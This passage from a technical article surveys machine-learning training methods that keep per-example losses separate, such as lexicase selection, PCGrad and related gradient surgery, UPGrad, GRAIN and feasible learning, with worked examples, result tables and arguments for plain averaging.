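Priorities also differed by company, with Claude models tending to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. This looks more like each company's models having one consistent style than a blend of styles. But the study compared only one answer from each model, so it can't show whether a model would choose differently if asked again. It also didn't vary the training data, so it can't show that conflicting principles caused the disagreement.

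The judges also often disagreed, with each pair reaching the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. In one case, a user wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it for leaving out established science. If models like these provide the training signal, the verdict on an answer can depend on which judge scored it, and the model being trained isn't shown which judge that was.

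Developers can reduce such conflicts by writing down which principle takes priority. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tests constitutions that do this, reversing one priority rule at a time while keeping the surrounding rules fixed. The longest constitution has ten principles, twelve priority rules and four conditional or overriding rules. Ten principles form 45 pairs, so twelve priority rules can settle every conflict only if some priorities follow from others.

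## Training methods that do not average over examples

Some training methods keep the losses on different examples separate instead of averaging them. They select models one example at a time, look for steps that don't raise the loss on any example, or require every loss to stay below a limit. If a model can't fit all its examples, these methods still have to leave some with a higher loss than the model could reach on them alone, but they may not be the same examples as with averaging.

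### Uncompromising problems

Genetic programming evolves computer programs. It runs a population of programs on a set of test cases, chooses some of them as parents, and makes new programs by changing and recombining the parents. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, studied how to choose parents for what they call uncompromising problems. If e(p, t) is the error of program p on test case t, then p solves such a problem exactly when

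e(p, t) ≤ e(q, t) for every test case t and every program q in the search space.

Counting the words in a file is an uncompromising problem, because a program that miscounts some files is useless. Controlling a wind turbine may not be one, since the best settings for light winds can be poor for strong winds, and an operator would accept settings in between.

An uncompromising problem may have no solution. For targets of 0 and 10, the two-parameter model from the first section can meet the condition, but the one-parameter model can't, because w = 0 is best for one target and w = 10 for the other.

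### Selecting on one test case at a time

A common way to choose parents is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and keeps the one with the lowest total error. Lexicase selection never adds up the errors. It works as follows:

1. Put the test cases in random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the programs with the lowest error on the next case, and continue in this way.
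4. Stop when one program is left. If several survive every case, pick one of them at random.

Suppose the population has three programs:

| Program | Error on case 1 | Error on case 2 | Error on case 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 |

P is a specialist that solves case 1 perfectly and does badly on the others. Only P survives if case 1 comes first, and only R survives if case 2 comes first. If case 3 comes first, Q and R tie, and then Q wins if case 1 is next and R wins if case 2 is next. Over the six possible orders, lexicase selection therefore picks R half the time, P a third of the time and Q a sixth of the time, whereas a tournament among all three would always pick Q.

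Keeping P preserves its solution to case 1, which its offspring may combine with better results on the other cases. Helmuth and colleagues compared how often each method led to a program with no errors:

| Problem | Lexicase selection | Best tournament result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a formula in a small algebra | 99% | 7% |
| Multiplying two 3-bit numbers | 100% | 0% |
| Computing factorials | 51% | 1% |
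| Counting characters, words and lines | 5.5% | 0% |

Each generation took about twice as long with lexicase selection on the algebra problem and at least six times as long on multiplication. A third method, which adds up the errors but gives more credit for cases that few programs solve, reached 73% on the algebra problem, so changing how much each case counts can recover much of lexicase selection's advantage.

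All four problems have perfect solutions, so the test cases were compatible and the tournaments failed because of how they searched. When cases do conflict, lexicase selection favours programs that do well on some cases and badly on others. If Q's error on case 3 were 2.1 instead of 2, the method would never pick Q, even though Q would still have the lowest average error.

Ni, Ding and Spector (2024), in *DALex*, found that weighted sums of errors can select nearly the same programs as lexicase selection. Their method draws new random weights for each selection and picks the program with the lowest weighted error. The weights usually differ by many orders of magnitude, so one case dominates, as the first case does in lexicase selection. With weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.1 on the three cases above, P has a weighted error of 0.9, Q 2.22 and R 4.21, so P wins. The match is exact only in the limit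 of infinitely unequal weights. Ni and colleagues conclude that a method loses information by using a single unweighted sum for every selection, not by summing errors in itself.

### Lexicase selection for neural networks

Ding and Spector made an early attempt to apply the idea to neural networks. Their method, gradient lexicase selection, makes four copies of a network in each round and trains each copy on a different random quarter of the data. It then tests the copies on training images one at a time, dropping any copy that gets an image wrong when another gets it right. If all the remaining copies get an image wrong, it picks one of them at random. The next round starts from the last copy left.

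Each copy still trains on the average loss over its quarter of the data, so only the choice between copies avoids averaging. In tests of seven kinds of network on three image datasets, accuracy on new images rose in 17 of the 21 combinations, by at most 0.7 percentage points. For MobileNetV2, a network designed to be small, accuracy fell by 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 points on CIFAR-100.

Two controls used the same four copies but chose between them at random or by their average accuracy. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

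| Accuracy on new images | Ordinary training | Random choice | Best average | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.85% | 92.97% | 93.12% | 93.40% |
| ResNet18 | 94.82% | 94.99% | 94.90% | 95.35% |
| SENet18 | 94.69% | 95.04% | 95.01% | 95.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.37% | 94.02% | 93.91% | 93.97% |

For SENet18, choosing at random gave about half the gain, so part of the benefit came from training separate copies. Lexicase selection added a little more in every row except the last. MobileNetV2 got worse under all three methods, which suggests that the split training caused the decline, not the way of choosing. Ding and Spector estimate that the method takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

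### Can nine right answers outweigh one wrong one?

Ding and Spector motivated their method with the batch of ten images from the first section, in which training on the average may leave one image wrong in order to improve nine that are already right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 on each of the nine images and 0.01 on the tenth. Each image's slope is one minus this probability, so the nine slopes add up to 0.45, compared with 0.99 for the tenth. If a change to the network moved all ten scores by the same amount, but moved the tenth in the opposite direction from the other nine, training on the average would raise the tenth score and lower the others.

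For the nine to win, the network's parameters must affect their scores more strongly. Let N be the length of the gradient of each of their scores, T the length for the tenth image's score, and −c the cosine similarity between the tenth gradient and each of the others. Counting only the scores for the right answers, a small training step raises the loss on the tenth image when

0.45 · c · N > 0.99 · T, or N / T > 2.2 / c.

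The gradients of the nine must be at least 2.2 times as long if the gradients are directly opposed (c = 1), and at least 22 times as long if they are only slightly opposed (c = 0.1). The requirement gets stricter as the nine improve. When their probabilities reach 0.99, their gradients must be at least 11 times as long in the directly opposed case.

A larger majority can make up for weaker gradients. With c = 1 and gradients of equal length, 20 images at 0.95 would outweigh the tenth image. He and Zou's example, in which 100 easy examples outweigh a hard one, works this way. Even then, the conflict may disappear later in training.

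Better accuracy on new images doesn't show that ordinary training had compromised on its training images. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) trained a similar ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and its average training loss was 0.002. The network still fitted a few images poorly. Its highest loss on a single image was about 2.4, which means it gave the right answer a probability of about 9%. But Ding and Spector's gains could also come from the regularizing effect of repeatedly splitting the data and restarting from one copy.

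The other evidence is that the network's internal activations were more varied, which doesn't measure compromise either. A direct test would identify the training images that ordinary training fits poorly, check whether lexicase selection fits them better, and see whether the gain on new images disappears when those training images are removed.

### Steps that harm no example

Gradient surgery changes the training step itself. Researchers developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once, with one gradient per task. PCGrad, a well-known version, looks for pairs of gradients with a negative inner product and removes the part of each that opposes the other:

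g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂.

CAGrad considers only directions within a set distance of the average gradient. For each direction, it finds the loss that improves least, then picks the direction where that improvement is largest. The min-norm rule, also known as MGDA, takes a weighted average of the gradients and chooses the weights that make the result as short as possible.

The table applies these rules to the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 0.5) from the section on cancelling gradients, with a learning rate of 0.1. The PCGrad row uses the average of the two corrected gradients. For CAGrad, the maximum distance between the update and the average gradient is half the average gradient's length.

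| Rule | Combined gradient | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.50, 0.75) | −0.225 | +0.063 |
| PCGrad | (0.03, 1.35) | −0.144 | −0.061 |
| CAGrad | (0.06, 0.86) | −0.105 | −0.030 |
| Min-norm | (−0.07, 0.69) | −0.049 | −0.049 |

None of the three rules raises the second loss in this example, but only the min-norm rule always avoids raising any loss when steps are small. With more than two gradients, PCGrad can remove one conflict and create another. CAGrad can raise a loss if its update must stay too close to the average gradient, as it would here if the limit were a fifth of that gradient's length.

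If a training rule never raises the loss on any example, it must stop when no step can lower the loss on all of them. In the one-parameter model with targets 0 and 10, the two gradients have opposite signs whenever w is between 0 and 10. If training starts at w = 1, PCGrad and the min-norm rule both leave it there, with losses of 1 and 81. The starting point therefore determines which example keeps the higher loss. Plain averaging moves w to 5, and so does CAGrad, because its update stays close to the average gradient.

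### Treating every example as an objective

Quinton and Rey applied this idea to single training examples, an approach they call instance-wise risk minimization. Their rule, UPGrad, replaces each example's gradient with the nearest direction that conflicts with none of the gradients, then averages the results. For two gradients, the result is the same as in the PCGrad row of the table. Comparing every example in a dataset at each step would take too much computation, so they used random batches, typically of 32 images.

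Quinton and Rey tested UPGrad on six image datasets, using 1,024 training images from each and tuning the learning rate separately for every rule. On all six, the average training loss fell faster with UPGrad than with plain averaging, even though plain averaging directly minimizes that loss. They suggest that UPGrad keeps easy images from outweighing hard ones early in training. Consistent with this, UPGrad's steps differed most from the average gradient early on and moved closer to it later.

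UPGrad reached a lower average loss than training on the average did, which therefore had not reached the minimum. This shows that UPGrad trained faster, but it doesn't show that UPGrad reached a fairer compromise. The experiments also didn't measure accuracy on new images, and each UPGrad step takes more computation than an ordinary step.

The min-norm rule did poorly in these tests because one small gradient can stop it. Suppose the two losses are x² and y², and training has reached x = 0 and y = 5. The first gradient is zero, so the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is also zero and training stops, even though y could still fall to 0 without affecting the first loss. UPGrad avoids this problem because each gradient influences the step in proportion to its length.

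### GRAIN

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the data, can end with very different accuracy. To make fine-tuning more reliable, *GRAIN* (Bui, Yao and Wang, 2026) splits each batch into a few groups, usually at random, and combines the groups' gradients with the min-norm rule. It can also combine the gradients of consecutive batches. It still averages within each group, so a step can harm individual examples even if it harms no group.

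Bui and colleagues illustrate the problem with two runs of RoBERTa-large, a language model, learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One run reached 84.5% accuracy and the other 52.7%, little better than guessing. The researchers split each batch into two random groups and counted a step as cancellation if the groups' gradients had a negative cosine similarity and were also short on average. Cancellation occurred in 43.2% of steps in the failed run and 12.4% in the successful one.

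This comparison doesn't show that cancellation caused the failure. Gradients counted as short if they were below the 25th percentile of the successful run, which limited the cancellation rate to 25% in that run but not in the failed one. A network that has settled into guessing may also have short gradients whose direction is mostly noise, so cancellation could be a result of the failure.

GRAIN's results are stronger evidence that it helps. These are some of the average accuracies over ten seeds for language models answering medical research questions (PubMedQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

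| Task and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | PCGrad | GRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, Qwen 7B | 72.60% | 66.40% | 74.15% |
| PubMedQA, Mistral 7B | 46.05% | 69.90% | 67.60% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 14B | 82.94% | 86.40% | 85.53% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 47.95% | 48.14% | 49.67% |

GRAIN helped most where ordinary fine-tuning sometimes collapsed. On PubMedQA with Mistral 7B, it cut the standard deviation across seeds from 19 percentage points to 0.6. PCGrad had a higher average there and on GSM8K with Qwen 14B, but GRAIN was ahead in the other six combinations of task and model.

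Accuracy also depended on how many groups each batch was split into and how many consecutive batches were combined. On PubMedQA with Qwen 7B, using two groups without combining batches gave 71.75%, below ordinary fine-tuning. Using four groups and combining two consecutive batches gave the best result. Combining four consecutive batches reduced accuracy by four to five points, perhaps because the older gradients were out of date.

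Wrong labels undermine methods that emphasize high losses, but GRAIN still improved accuracy when researchers randomly changed between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did so in all 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. This may be because mislabeled images often have long gradients, which the min-norm rule tends to give less weight.

### A limit on every loss

Ramirez and colleagues introduced feasible learning, which accepts any model whose loss on every training example is at most a limit ε, instead of minimizing the average loss. In the one-parameter model with three copies of a and one of b, averaging leaves a loss of 56.25 on b. With ε = 36, feasible learning accepts any w from 4 to 6, however many copies of a there are. With ε below 25, no value of w is acceptable.

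To find an acceptable model, the method gives each example a weight λᵢ, which starts at zero. Each time the example comes up, the method updates the weight by

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + η · (fᵢ − ε)),

where η controls the speed of the change. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the losses. An example gains weight while its loss is above the limit and loses weight while it is below. Training on the worst-group loss also raises the weight of badly fitted cases, but it keeps trying to lower the highest loss, whereas feasible learning has no reason to go below the limit.

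On CIFAR-10, Ramirez and colleagues tried a limit of zero and a limit of 0.51, which requires a probability of at least 60% for the right answer:

| Training method | Average training loss | Highest training loss | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 2.37 | 93.2% |
| Limit of 0 | 0.003 | 3.08 | 92.7% |
| Limit of 0.51 | 0.015 | 4.99 | 91.8% |

Neither version kept every loss within its limit, and the highest loss was no lower than with ordinary training. Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that training will meet it, even for a network that can fit nearly all the images.

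Conflicting labels can make a limit impossible to meet. UTKFace, a set of photographs for age estimation, includes duplicate photographs labeled with different ages, so no model can have zero loss on all of them. With a limit of zero, the weights of such examples can keep growing and destabilize training. Training with this limit gave an average squared error of 0.083 on the training images, compared with 0.026 for ordinary training, and a highest error of 0.87, compared with 0.37.

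To deal with impossible limits, Ramirez and colleagues let each example exceed the limit by some slack, at a cost that grows with the square of the slack. This is equivalent to minimizing

Σ max(fᵢ − ε, 0)²,

so it brings back a sum over examples, and with it compromise. With three copies of a, one of b and a limit of 16, the one-parameter model would settle at about w = 4.6. The majority still has more influence, but much less than under plain averaging.

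With a well-chosen penalty on slack, the average error on UTKFace fell to 0.006 and the highest error to 0.30. Both were higher with ordinary training, which therefore had not reached the lowest average error possible, so part of the improvement came from better optimization. With a penalty one-tenth as large, the highest error rose to an average of 2.6 across runs and varied widely between them.

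A clearer trade-off appeared when the researchers trained two language models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

| Model and method | Average training loss | Highest training loss | Average loss on new pairs | Highest loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.387 | 3.77 | 0.395 | 3.40 |
| Llama, limit with slack | 0.401 | 2.84 | 0.424 | 2.69 |
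| Zephyr, ordinary | 0.269 | 3.35 | 0.402 | 7.42 |
| Zephyr, limit with slack | 0.321 | 1.37 | 0.457 | 5.35 |

For both models, the highest loss fell and the average loss rose, on training pairs and new ones. This would be expected if ordinary training had fit some hard pairs poorly to lower the average. It doesn't show whether those pairs were worth fitting, since some of the preferences may have been wrong. Ramirez and colleagues note that mislabeled examples tend to receive large weights, so the weights can help find possible errors in the data. In UTKFace, the most heavily weighted photographs included a blurred one, one of an unusually old person, and repeated pictures of one person with different ages.

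### The case for plain averaging

Two studies from 2022 challenged the benefits of gradient surgery. One of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), compared PCGrad, the min-norm rule and several similar methods with adding up the task losses. When training included standard techniques such as early stopping and dropout, none of these methods consistently did better than the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation.

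In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into two other languages. They traced the trade-off between the two languages as a curve by varying each language's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. For French and Chinese, every multi-task optimization method they tried gave a result on this curve, so a fixed share could match it. In most runs, the weights these methods gave the languages barely changed during training.

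Translation into French and Romanian gave a different result, because the data contained about 41 million French examples but only 610,000 Romanian ones. On new text, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The special methods weighted the languages almost equally and did noticeably worse. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that such methods prevent overfitting well. The two studies therefore reach the same conclusion about averaging but different conclusions about what the special methods do.

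Computing a separate gradient for each language also cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues got better results from the same computing time by making the model four times as deep and training it with a fixed share for each language, which improved both languages whatever the balance between them. The larger model reduced the conflict between the languages, which gradient surgery had not done.

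They trace many of the reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. When they simulated searches over only three learning rates, the results varied six to seven times as much as they did between random seeds. Repeating an experiment with several seeds is therefore not enough to show that one method is better. GRAIN's results were more consistent across its ten seeds, but some of its smaller gains in accuracy could depend on how well each method was tuned.

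These studies support summing losses with suitable weights, which aren't always equal. A developer training on two languages can try nine splits and pick the best, but nobody can tune 50,000 weights by hand, one for each training image. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from methods such as feasible learning, which set these weights automatically. The studies also compared different tasks, while GRAIN mostly compares random groups of examples from the same task.

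Another reason to average is that gradients from random groups are noisy estimates of the same slope, so they may differ only by chance. Suppose the true slope is 1 and two groups give estimates of 3 and −1. Their average is exactly right, but the min-norm rule treats them as a conflict and gives a step of zero. Quinton and Rey cite theoretical work on a three-way trade-off between optimization, generalization and avoiding conflict, so a rule that prevents harm to every group in a batch may do worse on new data.
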